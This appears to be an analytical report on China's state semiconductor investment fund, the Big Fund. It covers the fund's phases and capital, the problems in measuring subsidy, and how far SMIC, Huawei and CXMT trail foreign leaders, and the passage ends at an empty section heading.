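# Western Assessments of How Well China's Big Fund Has Worked

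## What the Big Fund is and who assesses it

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is a state-backed investor that buys stakes in Chinese semiconductor companies. The Chinese government set it up in September 2014 and added further phases in 2019 and 2024, each a separate company with its own capital. Its holdings include SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, and makers of memory chips, silicon wafers, chipmaking machines and design software. The Big Fund is the best-known part of China's support for its chip industry, which also includes tax relief, cheap loans and local government funds.

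### Origins, owners and capital

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published national guidelines for the chip industry. It promised a "leading group" of senior officials to direct policy, a national investment fund, easier credit and tax breaks, according to China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014). The official reasons were to catch up with foreign leaders and protect national security. He's *Will new policy in China trigger big changes?* reports that industry revenue was to reach 350 billion yuan in 2015 and then grow by more than 20 per cent a year until 2020. Revenue in 2013 had been about 251 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be among the world's leaders in every main part of the supply chain.

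The industry ministry announced the fund in October 2014 without giving its size. China Daily's *China sets up investment fund for integrated circuit industry* (2014) lists the founders as the investment arm of China Development Bank, the state tobacco company, the phone operator China Mobile, and investment companies such as E-Town Capital. Caixin's *Another 'Big Fund' Honcho Under Corruption Probe* (2022) lists the Ministry of Finance as the largest shareholder, with roughly 37 per cent. China Development Bank has about 22 per cent and China Tobacco 11.

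People usually measure the fund by its registered capital, the sum its shareholders have pledged. Phase I had 138.7 billion yuan, the figure Japan's economy ministry, METI, also uses for the fund's size. Phase II had 204.1 billion. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024) covered the launch of Phase III, which has 344 billion, slightly more than the first two phases together. Six big state-owned banks pledged a third of Phase III's capital.

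A pledge may exceed what shareholders have paid in, and what they have paid in may exceed what the fund has invested. Even specialists blur this. The Berlin institute MERICS, one of the five assessors below, writes in MERICS's *Semiconductors*, its overview page, that China has "invested" more than 686 billion yuan through the fund. That is simply the registered capital of the three phases added up. (The timeline on the same page gives phases II and III as 2 trillion and 3.4 trillion yuan, ten times too much, so it is worth checking any figure for the fund against a second source.)

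### Chipmaking terms and the export controls

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC is the world leader, and SMIC is its main Chinese counterpart. A foundry must spend billions of dollars on a factory before it can sell any chips, which is one reason a state investor would start there.

Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a node and label it in nanometres (nm), such as 28 nm or 7 nm. Smaller numbers indicate more advanced processes. The labels stopped matching any particular measurement on the chip long ago, and one company's 7 nm process may not be equivalent to another's. Legacy chips are made with older processes, usually 28 nm and above. They go into cars, appliances and industrial machines, and China makes many of them.

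Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer costs about the same to process whether 30 or 90 per cent of its chips work, so each working chip costs three times as much at the lower yield. A company can therefore reach an advanced node, meaning it can produce some chips there, and still be unable to make money from them.

EUV lithography prints circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, which can draw finer lines than older deep-ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. A factory without EUV can still reach 7 nm by printing a layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. But each extra pass takes time and adds another chance of error, which tends to lower yield.

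The US export controls began with the telecoms group Huawei. In 2019 the US put Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and in May 2020 it barred companies anywhere in the world from using American technology to supply the firm. In October 2022 it extended the controls to China as a whole, covering both the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The US tightened the rules a year later, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own limits on chipmaking tools. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 the Biden administration was pressing both countries to stop servicing Chinese firms too. In December 2024 the US extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. But in January 2026, according to MERICS, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China under strict conditions.

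### How the fund invests

The Big Fund is a government guidance fund, a Chinese type of investment fund that mixes state and other capital and has to earn returns while serving industrial policy. A management company, Sino IC Capital, has run its investments from the start. The fund usually takes a minority stake in a chip company, often before the company goes public, holds the stake for years, and sells it at a profit. It also invests through other funds. In January 2025, phase III and a partner launched a separate AI fund with 60 billion yuan. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, covered the launch.

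Phase I is now well into selling its stakes. Wei (2025), in *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong*, described plans to sell up to 3 per cent of Piotech, which makes chipmaking equipment, for about 2.6 billion yuan. The fund had invested before Piotech's listing and was still its largest shareholder. It had also cut its stake in Naura, another equipment maker, to below 5 per cent after nearly a decade. More sales followed in early 2026, when Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported that the earlier phases had entered their "exit cycle".

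One of these companies, the chip designer Anlogic, expected to lose 230–280 million yuan in 2025, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a summary of Caixin's reporting. Investors cited in the summary attributed the fund's share sales to the age of its first two phases, and expected phase III to be more cautious after corruption cases brought down several of the fund's executives. An analyst in South China Morning Post's *China's state semiconductor fund trims holdings in SMIC* said of an earlier round of sales that established design firms no longer needed the fund because private investors now wanted chip stocks. Such investors "were hard to come by" in 2014 and 2015, the analyst said.

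In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder. The deal is a useful example of how the fund works, partly because the fund paid no cash.

SMIC owned 51 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary, SMNC, which runs a factory for what Caixin (2025) calls mature-node chips. The Big Fund owned 32 per cent, and four Beijing investment companies owned the rest. SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, a stock exchange filing from December 2025, set out terms for buying all of them out. An appraiser valued SMNC at 82.9 billion yuan, roughly twice its book value. SMIC would pay 40.6 billion yuan for the outside 49 per cent, entirely in new SMIC shares. The Big Fund would exchange its stake, priced at 26.5 billion yuan, for 357 million of those shares.

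Chinese rules let a company issue shares for an acquisition at no less than 80 per cent of a recent average price. For those shares, the parties used the lowest of the three averages that the rules allow, which gave a price of 74.20 yuan a share. According to SMIC's circular to shareholders, this was 35 per cent below the market price on the day the parties signed, and 39 per cent below it on the day in December when they settled the final terms. At the December market price, the fund's new shares were worth about 43.8 billion yuan, compared with 26.5 billion for what it gave up. The fund could not sell the shares for a year, and the comparison depends on the accuracy of the appraisal of SMNC. Still, if either side got a bargain, it seems more likely to have been the fund.

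Cao (2026), of the South China Morning Post, described the completed deal as the largest merger or acquisition ever on the Star Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies, and took it as a sign that Beijing still relies on the fund to finance the industry's expansion. That seems only partly right, because any money the fund spent on its stake in SMNC was spent before the swap, which gave SMIC full ownership of a factory it already controlled but no new money to build another.

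The final stake was also smaller than the 8.66 per cent projected in SMIC's filing. The completion figures in 中华网's *科创板史上最大资产重组案正式收官！中芯国际获大基金入股 大基金成第三大股东* (2026), a Chinese news report, come to 6.80 per cent, with phase II holding a further 1.49 per cent. Most of the gap arose because the fund cut its older holding of Hong Kong shares from 383 million to 225 million in the meantime, even as it rose in the ranking of SMIC's shareholders.

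### From factories to tools and AI chips

Phase I put 60–70 per cent of its capital into chip manufacturing and only about 1 per cent each into equipment and materials, according to industry data cited by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2025). This made sense while Chinese firms could buy foreign machines freely. Phase II began in 2019, the year of the first measures against Huawei. It focused more on the supply chain, but manufacturing remained its priority. Its largest single investment was US$1.5 billion in SMIC, and it also backed China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC.

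Phase III started after the 2022 controls, when the missing machines had become the obvious problem. In June 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the fund planned to concentrate on weak points such as lithography and chip-design software. In August 2026 news emerged that phase III now favoured AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together in one unit. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), the English-language report behind this news, relays the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, and its details differ somewhat from the headline version.

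The most active area in that report is equipment and materials. Investment in packaging has been slow, with two disclosed deals: 300 million yuan for a 31.58 per cent stake in Tiansui Xinyuan, which has image-processing designs for cars, and an 18 per cent stake in Anhui Juhe, which packages chips in Hefei. The AI investments are more varied and include YunSilicon, which makes chips for fast connections between computers, TsingMicro, whose chips compute inside memory, and a developer of general-purpose AI accelerators. The fund has invested in high-bandwidth memory only indirectly, by putting 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for bonding and stacking memory chips. None of the deals TrendForce names is in lithography or design software.

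Piotech Jianke is a spin-off of Piotech, the toolmaker whose shares phase I has been selling. This is roughly how the phases are meant to work together: the fund takes old money out of a company that can now rely on the stock market for funding and puts new money into a riskier one. Piotech Jianke lost 37 million yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of just 1.1 million.

The two sums that the August report gives for phase III, 300 million and 450 million yuan, come to about 0.2 per cent of the phase's registered capital of 344 billion yuan. Other deals are known, including one in the materials firm Nantong Crystal, and in March 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the Big Fund had backed Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots. The fund does seem to be turning towards tools and AI chips, but it is much less clear where most of the money will go.

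### The five assessors

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, writes about technology and national security, mainly for American policymakers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large independent think tank also in Washington, covers a broader range of subjects, from defence to trade, for a similar audience. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) works only on China, mostly for European governments, companies and the public.

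The other two are a trade association and a congressional commission. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents the US chip industry and lobbies for its members. Those members compete with the companies that the Big Fund supports, and many also earn a good part of their revenue in China. They have reason to stress how much help their Chinese rivals get, but also to worry about controls that would lose them Chinese customers. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its members, and its annual report recommends legislation. These roles affect which questions the SIA and the commission ask, but don't make their figures wrong.

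People who call the Big Fund effective may mean different things. They may mean that it raised a lot of capital and perhaps drew in other investors, or that Chinese chipmakers are now closer to the technology frontier in nodes, yields and tools. They may also mean additionality, the progress that would not have happened without the fund.

MERICS gives both the 686 billion yuan and an estimate that SMIC is roughly five years behind TSMC, judging by when each produced 7 nm chips. These figures don't show that the money caused the progress. Over the same years, Huawei was also putting its own effort into Chinese chips, and the export controls gave Chinese firms a new reason to buy from each other, as a commentator in Fortune argued. Showing additionality requires an estimate of what SMIC and the rest would have done without the Big Fund. That estimate may well be different for 2014, when hardly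 anyone else wanted to invest, than for 2024.

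## How much money: the fund, state support and subsidy

People quote sums for the Big Fund that measure several different things. Suppose, for example, that shareholders pledge 100 million yuan to a state fund, which has so far spent 60 million on shares in a chipmaker. A private investor would have paid only 54 million for those shares. The city where the chipmaker has its factory also gives the company a grant of 10 million.

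The fund's registered capital is then 100 million yuan, and it has invested 60 million of that. State support, meaning all the help the chipmaker gets from every level of government, is 70 million. The subsidy, the part that is a gift, is 16 million, made up of the grant and the 6 million that the fund overpaid. Each number is correct, but the largest is about six times the smallest, so it matters which one a headline uses.

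### The fund's own money

The three phases have a combined registered capital of about 687 billion yuan, or $96 billion at roughly 7.15 yuan to the dollar. MERICS gives the same total, which excludes local government support. Its timeline contains a tenfold error in the yuan figures that can be corrected using the euro amounts beside them. It lists phase II as 2 trillion yuan, or 25.6 billion euros, which implies a rate of 78 yuan to the euro, while the total on the same page implies a normal rate of 7.8.

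It is less clear how much of this capital the fund has invested, because the published counts are old and don't agree. SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) put the fund's investments at $39 billion by July of that year. Ebrahimi reports in *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* (SME means semiconductor manufacturing equipment) that by March 2022 phase II had announced investments of 79 billion yuan, out of a target of about 201 billion, in 38 companies.

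At the exchange rate of the time, $39 billion was about 250 billion yuan. Even if phase I had already invested all its capital, phase II would have had to invest more than 110 billion yuan to reach that total, but eight months later it had announced only 79 billion. SIA may have included money that the fund had taken out of one company and put into another, or it may have counted commitments. Both counts are below the two phases' combined capital of about $48 billion.

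Guidance funds in general fall short even earlier, when they raise less money than officials announced. CSET found that by early 2020 China's guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 per cent of their combined target of 11 trillion. *Red Ink*, a CSIS study of Chinese industrial policy (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), gives figures of 5.65 trillion raised and 11.5 trillion targeted by the end of 2020. The Big Fund's registered capital is more certain than these targets because named shareholders have pledged it. But a total that counts announced funds at their full target size could easily be twice what those funds ever have to invest.

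### Where the $142 billion comes from

The most widely used dollar figure, $142 billion, appears in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a May 2024 report by Boston Consulting Group and SIA (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024). A chart in the report shows China with that amount "in equity funds" and lists the Big Fund's three phases and local funds underneath. The report doesn't show the addition, but the figures in its appendix add up to exactly that amount: $20 billion for phase I, $32 billion for phase II, $40 billion for phase III, and $50 billion for at least 15 provincial and municipal funds.

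Most of the $142 billion is capital that funds had raised, and the rest is Phase III's $40 billion target. Phase III was still seeking that money when the report went to press, and it launched the same month with rather more. The $142 billion excludes grants, tax breaks and cheap loans, although the report describes all of them. Phases I and II, the only ones that existed before 2024, make up about a third of the total.

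The local funds are the hardest part to check. In 2021 SIA put the total for "more than 15" of them at $25 billion, half the later figure. New fundraising may explain the difference, but neither document says so.

The same chart compares China with five other governments:

| Government | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| China | $142 billion | Capital of state-backed equity funds, raised or targeted |
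| South Korea | $55 billion | Expected tax relief |
| European Union | $47 billion | Listed as grants, but the appendix describes public and private money that the EU hopes to mobilise |
| United States | $39 billion | Manufacturing grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act |
| Japan | $17.5 billion | Grants |
| Taiwan | $16 billion | Tax credits of about $2.25 billion a year for seven years |

The amounts in the table cover different kinds of support. A company that gets an American grant keeps the money, while a company that gets money from the Big Fund gives up shares that the fund can later sell. The American figure also omits a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, $13.2 billion for research and training, and any incentives from individual states. For China, the table omits most local government support other than local funds. Ratios between the rows therefore don't mean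 much, though it seems safe to say that China has put far more state capital into chip companies than anyone else in the table.

In March 2026 CSIS published *The Power of Innovation*, by its China specialist Scott Kennedy, which turns the chart in *Emerging Resilience* into a graph of "Semiconductor Industrial Policy Spending, 2014–2023". Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, then reported that China had spent 3.6 times as much as the United States over the decade. But *Emerging Resilience* attaches no such period to its chart, and the dates don't fit the figures. Phase III did not exist in 2023, the American grants became law only in August 2022, and Taiwan's credits run for years into the future.

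### Could the Big Fund have invested $140 billion?

*The Power of Innovation* says in its text that the Big Fund itself invested over $140 billion in the decade after 2014, and cites its graph as support. But in the graph, the same sum is the total for all industrial policy spending.

The version in the text, that the Big Fund invested $140 billion in ten years, is almost certainly wrong because the fund had too little capital. Phases I and II together had about $48 billion. Adding all the money pledged to phase III brings the total to $96 billion, and phase III had barely begun by the end of the decade. A fund can invest more than its capital by selling shares and reinvesting the proceeds. But to reach $140 billion, the first two phases would have had to invest their entire capital almost three times over in ten years, and the Big Fund usually holds its stakes for years.

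Kennedy's figure of over $140 billion already includes phase III, but Kennedy then describes phase III as a further round of $47.5 billion. A reader who adds the two will count phase III twice and get nearly $190 billion.

This mistake concerns one number, and Kennedy's wider judgement of Chinese chipmaking rests mostly on other evidence. But it affects any estimate of what China got for its money, because putting the fund's investment at three times its likely size makes each dollar look much less productive.

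### SIA's two figures of $150 billion

SIA has used a figure of $150 billion in two quite different ways. *Taking Stock* states that the Chinese government is investing "well over $150 billion from 2014 through 2030" in semiconductors. The paper came out in 2021, so more than half of that period still lay ahead, and the figure is partly a forecast. The paper gives no derivation. It does list some components:

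- $73 billion in national and local funds
- more than $50 billion in grants, equity investments and low-interest loans
- a corporate tax exemption that could be worth over $20 billion

The three components come to $143 billion. Two of them are minimums, so "well over $150 billion" is possible, but the $50 billion may include some of the same money as the $73 billion, because the funds make equity investments. The $73 billion also conflicts with SIA's figures of $21 billion for phase I, over $35 billion for phase II and $25 billion for local funds, which add up to at least $81 billion. The total of $73 billion works only if the two national phases come to $48 billion, which is what their capital in yuan implies. The $35 billion for phase II looks like the error, since that phase's capital of 204.1 billion yuan was worth about $29 billion when it began.

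The other $150 billion figure appears in SIA's *Written Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025), sent to the US Trade Representative that September. According to this filing, China's 2014 guidelines "called for a $150 billion National Integrated Circuit Fund" with central and provincial backing. This describes a planned fund. China's industry ministry gave no size when it announced the actual fund a few months later. Phase I raised about $22 billion at the exchange rate of the time, roughly a seventh of the supposed plan, and the three phases together have not reached $150 billion.

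The later document can't confirm the earlier one, because a target for one fund in 2014 is not evidence of what all levels of government would spend by 2030.

### How much of a share purchase is a gift?

None of these totals measures subsidy. To calculate how much of an investment is subsidy, analysts have to estimate what a private investor would have offered, and there are two main ways to do that.

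When the state buys shares in a company, *Red Ink* counts only the premium over the market price as support, on the grounds that the company gets most of the benefit at the time of purchase. But state funds often buy into unlisted companies and rarely disclose what they paid per share, so DiPippo and colleagues assume a premium of 10 per cent for every country they study. They reason that in China, so much state money goes into a limited number of companies that it must push up valuations. That seems plausible, but the 10 per cent figure is still a guess.

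On this assumption, if the Big Fund invested all 687 billion yuan, the subsidy would be about 69 billion yuan, or a little under $10 billion, spread over many years. For the $142 billion, the same calculation gives a subsidy of about $14 billion, well below the American grants. The calculation leaves out all Chinese grants, tax breaks and cheap loans, so it doesn't show that America subsidises chips more. The premium can also be negative. In the SMIC share swap of 2026, the fund received shares whose market value was well above the appraised value of what it gave up.

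The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, looks instead at what the state earns after investing. *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective*, by OECD staff Sauvage and Steidl (2022), sets out the method. It compares the return that a government-invested company makes with the return private investors would demand, and treats a persistent shortfall as below-market equity.

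Suppose the state invests 1 billion yuan in a chipmaker that earns 4 per cent a year, when private investors would want 10 per cent. The shortfall is 60 million yuan a year, or 300 million over five years. *Red Ink* would count a single premium of 100 million for the same purchase. The two methods can therefore differ by a factor of three on the same facts.

The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019) examines 21 large chip companies, which received more than $50 billion in government support of all kinds between 2014 and 2018. Four were Chinese: SMIC, Hua Hong, the packaging firm JCET and Tsinghua Unigroup. DiPippo and colleagues report that Chinese companies received 86 per cent of the below-market equity in the study. TechNode (2019), a news site that covers Chinese technology, adds that Samsung and Intel got about as much state funding as some of the Chinese firms,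 but that it made up a much smaller share of their operations because their revenues were so much higher.

The published figures suggest that the four Chinese firms received a subsidy of roughly $10 billion through below-market equity over five years. Cheap loans and below-market equity together made up about a third of the $50 billion, or some $17 billion. SIA, drawing on the same study, puts the Chinese firms' cheap loans at $4.85 billion, or 98 per cent of all such lending. That leaves around $12 billion of below-market equity for the whole sample, of which the Chinese firms received 86 per cent. The true figure could be well above or below $10 billion, since the OECD gives low, medium and high estimates for equity. The estimate also covers every state shareholder in those companies, so only part of the subsidy came from the Big Fund.

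Under the OECD's approach, it is hard to tell whether a chipmaker's low earnings reflect a subsidy. Earnings may be low because the state tolerates losses that a private owner would not, or because the company has just built several factories that have yet to pay off. For a while, both look like a subsidy in the accounts. The return that private investors would have demanded is also hardest to estimate for a company that no private investor wanted to fund, as was the case for many Chinese chip firms in 2014. The OECD seems well aware of this difficulty. Its *Quantifying the role of state enterprises in industrial subsidies* (2024) calls equity on favourable terms "especially hard to quantify".

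### What the totals leave out

The mistakes so far mostly make the totals too large: treating targets as money raised and capital as money invested, counting phase III twice, and treating the full price of shares as a gift. Omissions make the totals too small, and their effect may well be larger.

Counting only the Big Fund can miss most of the state's investment in Chinese chip-equipment makers. Ebrahimi collected data on this investment, estimating some figures for unlisted companies. In 2021 the central government, which in practice meant the Big Fund, invested $0.65 billion, while state-owned enterprises invested $2.61 billion. The fund supplied less than a fifth of the state's equity investment in both 2021 and 2022.

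The same firms received $0.87 billion in grants and tax credits in 2021, about 27 per cent of what the state invested in their shares. Ebrahimi concludes that subsidies were much smaller than equity investments, which is true of the cash amounts. But if only *Red Ink*'s 10 per cent premium on share purchases is counted as a subsidy, that year's purchases would have included about $0.33 billion of subsidy, and grants and tax credits would account for most of the total.

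Varadarajan and colleagues describe how local governments also provide land, electricity and water below cost, support that no figure for the Big Fund includes. They cite an earlier estimate that building and running a chip factory costs 37 per cent less in China than in the United States and attribute the gap to government support, though cheaper labour presumably explains some of it.

*Red Ink* is the most careful attempt to total China's industrial policy spending, but it covers all industries and gives no separate figure for chips. It put spending in 2019 at at least 1.73 per cent of GDP, or $248 billion, compared with 0.67 per cent for South Korea, the next highest. Later in 2022, Chen's *Big Spender* reported a revised estimate of 4.9 per cent, or $700 billion a year. The increase came mainly from Kennedy's recalculation of financial tools such as guidance funds and cheap credit, according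 to The Wire China, which published the article. The estimate nearly tripled within months, so it is a fairly weak basis for any precise claim about chips.

More recent work doesn't settle the matter. A new OECD report on Chinese industrial subsidies, covered by Euronews (2026), found that below-market loans were especially large. But *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, a Chinese critique in Pekingnology, argues that the OECD's figures cover mainly grants, tax preferences and cheap loans. If so, they are of little use in assessing a fund that buys shares. Support is also moving towards the forms that are hardest to price. RAND, an American research organisation, finds that direct subsidies and tax breaks in China have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, while the state relies more on guidance funds, targeted credit and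 purchasing rules.

DiPippo and colleagues suspect that government procurement is the most important tool missing from their estimate. SIA's 2025 filing describes an order that Chinese data centres use at least 50 per cent domestic chips. Such a rule can bring a chipmaker years of sales without directly costing the government anything, so none of these totals include it.

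## How close Chinese chipmakers are to the frontier

China's progress depends a good deal on the measure. MERICS estimates that SMIC's chipmaking technology is about five years behind TSMC's. SMIC earns 5 or 6 per cent of the world's foundry revenue. China accounts for 27 per cent of the value added in wafer fabrication, more than any other country, but Chinese companies sell almost no lithography machines. These figures are compatible, and the assessors differ mainly in which they stress.

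### A "disruptive failure"

In a March 2026 CSIS study, Kennedy sorts China's high-tech industries by whether they have succeeded or failed, and by whether they have disrupted the global industry or roughly conformed to it. He classes advanced semiconductors as a "disruptive failure", compared with a "conforming failure" for commercial aircraft.

Kennedy accepts that China has made substantial progress, but measures failure by how far the industry is behind the leaders. A Chinese industry source interviewed for the study was more positive, saying that people once could not compare the two countries' chip industries but can now say how many years or months China is behind. Kennedy finds this view understandable but thinks the gap in AI chips may well widen, because Nvidia keeps improving too. The study also quotes the analyst Jimmy Goodrich, who expects China to remain a "fast-follower".

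A country that advances exactly as fast as TSMC still fails this test, which measures relative distance. The test is fair because the State Council's 2014 guidelines aimed to put China among the world's leaders in every main part of the supply chain by 2030, though that deadline is still some years off.

The word "disruptive" refers both to the contest between governments over investment and trade restrictions and to Chinese firms' expansion and low prices in materials, legacy chips and memory. Kennedy says explicitly that technological breakthroughs are not the reason for the label. Because the contest includes American export controls, part of the label describes Washington's behaviour rather than that of Chinese chipmakers.

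Research spending is one reason to expect the gap to persist. US chip firms spend 17.7 per cent of their sales on research and development, while Chinese firms spend 9.2 per cent. US firms also have about eleven times the chip sales. If both averages hold across all those sales, US firms outspend Chinese firms on research and development by more than twenty to one.

### Can SMIC go below 7 nm?

Kennedy writes that without the most advanced lithography machines SMIC "will not be able to manufacture chips smaller than 7 nanometers". The best test of this claim so far is Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the processor with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process.

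Designers build a chip's logic from small standard blocks called cells, whose size depends largely on their height and the spacing of their transistor gates. SMIC's N+3 process has cells 228 nm high and gates 57 nm apart, compared with 240 nm and 57 nm on TSMC's N6. SMIC's previous process, N+2, had cells 252 nm high and gates about 63 nm apart, so an N+3 cell takes up roughly 18 per cent less area. Ahmad and Wagner class N+3 as a third-generation 7 nm process, about as dense as N6.

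SMIC achieved this through multiple patterning. For the fins, the upright strips of silicon that form the transistors, it appears to print a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and then turn each line into four with further processing steps. This leaves fins about 32 nm apart, much closer than the machine could print directly. The method works, but Ahmad and Wagner find that it makes SMIC's process more complex, less efficient and harder to control.

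Ahmad and Wagner's headline number is more flattering to SMIC. The finest wires on its N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in the chips Intel ships on 18A, its latest process. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call this measure cherry-picked, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports that N+3 is 38 per cent behind 18A in transistor density. TechInsights, a rival teardown firm, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

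The statement in the CSIS study has held up so far, if "7 nm" means a class of process, but it seems too strong as a prediction. Multiple patterning doesn't stop working at some fixed size, and Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to keep advancing by tightening design rules and moving power wiring to the back of the chip. Each step will add cost and risk, so cost seems more likely than technical feasibility to limit SMIC. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without a smaller node.

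### Counting the lag in years

MERICS arrives at a five-year lag by comparing TSMC's first 7 nm process, in 2018, with the 7 nm phone chip that SMIC made for Huawei in 2023. But SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips, and using those chips instead would make the lag four years.

The lag is longer at 5 nm. Huawei was one of TSMC's first 5 nm customers until export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. Five years later, Huawei's best phone chip from SMIC was still less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process allows. This lag will grow until SMIC matches that process. The five-year estimate from MERICS is fixed because it is based on a milestone SMIC has already passed, so it will understate SMIC's lag if SMIC is slowing down.

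Kennedy counts generations instead and puts SMIC at least two to three behind TSMC. This fits the teardown, since TSMC's 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm processes are one, two and three generations ahead of the 7 nm class.

A phone buyer would see a smaller gap. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as three-year-old Android flagships, but its efficiency is much worse. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and performs 20 per cent better on integer calculations. Some of this difference comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's process.

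### Yield and capacity

According to Kennedy, SMIC's yield is reportedly 20–40 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so roughly 450 chips would fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. About 400 would work at TSMC's yield, compared with 90 to 180 at SMIC's, so SMIC would need two to four and a half times as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

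These numbers are illustrative, because the study reports the yield range second-hand and doesn't tie it to a particular chip. Yields also tend to rise as engineers gain experience with a process, so a figure for one year may be badly wrong by the next.

Low yields have not kept SMIC's chips out of mass-market products. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That is impressive for a company that lost access to TSMC, though the figure doesn't show what each chip cost to make.

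Wafers used for phone chips can't be used for AI processors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited capacity in this class is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Kennedy likewise expects Chinese designers to compete for a finite supply "well into the future". Yield makes the shortage worse because AI processors are usually much larger than phone chips, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

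### AI chips and the gap in computing power

Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the world market for GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Kennedy considers Huawei's Ascend series the most serious Chinese challenger, but less powerful than Nvidia's chips. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, produced 100,000 chips in 2025, but these are also less powerful than Nvidia's. Cambricon, which has reportedly received money from Big Fund II, has a chip suited to running AI models but not to training them.

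In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar view in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, which has a chapter on China's attempt to control the "AI stack", from chips to finished models. The commission found that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors still trail those of the American firms Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). It also sees China behind in top-end chipmaking, memory and chipmaking tools, and in software, where Nvidia's CUDA is the standard that Chinese firms have to match, according to Stan's *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026).

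The commission calls the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". A country's computing power depends on the number and quality of its chips, including imported ones, so the gap reflects both what China can buy and how good its own processors are. Controls that stop China from buying Nvidia processors widen the gap at once, even if Huawei's next chip is excellent.

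Chinese customers still want Nvidia's products. Stan reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its Hopper data-centre chips in China in a single quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them, and that Chinese firms have used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in places such as Malaysia. This could mean that Chinese chips are worse or that there aren't enough of them, and probably both are true.

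Huawei now expects its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, with new models every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A faster design schedule would add to China's computing power only if Huawei can get enough of the chips made.

### Memory

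Kennedy is more favourable about China's progress in memory chips. China launched three memory makers in 2016 to take business from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron. One of them, YMTC, makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. It can now stack more than 232 layers of memory cells, which brings it somewhat closer to its Korean rivals. It also has a reputation for innovation in bonding memory to logic circuits. CXMT has made comparable progress in DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers.

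According to MERICS, China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6 to 5 per cent in four years. CXMT accounted for most of the increase and is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker by capacity. It has three factories in Beijing and Hefei and plans new plants in Shanghai with two to three times its Hefei capacity.

The same overview understates CXMT's current position by describing it as mainly a producer of older kinds of DRAM. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT's LPDDR5X, a much newer kind, in some of Huawei's top Mate 80 phones, in a package dated November 2025. CXMT's process was roughly one generation behind the one Samsung used for the memory in a sister model, and Samsung had been shipping that generation in volume since 2022. Ma reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its next DRAM platform.

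On this evidence, CXMT is closer to its rivals than SMIC is to TSMC. But AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which MERICS lists only as one of CXMT's ambitions, so its progress in ordinary DRAM doesn't yet remove the most important bottleneck for AI.

### Which market share?

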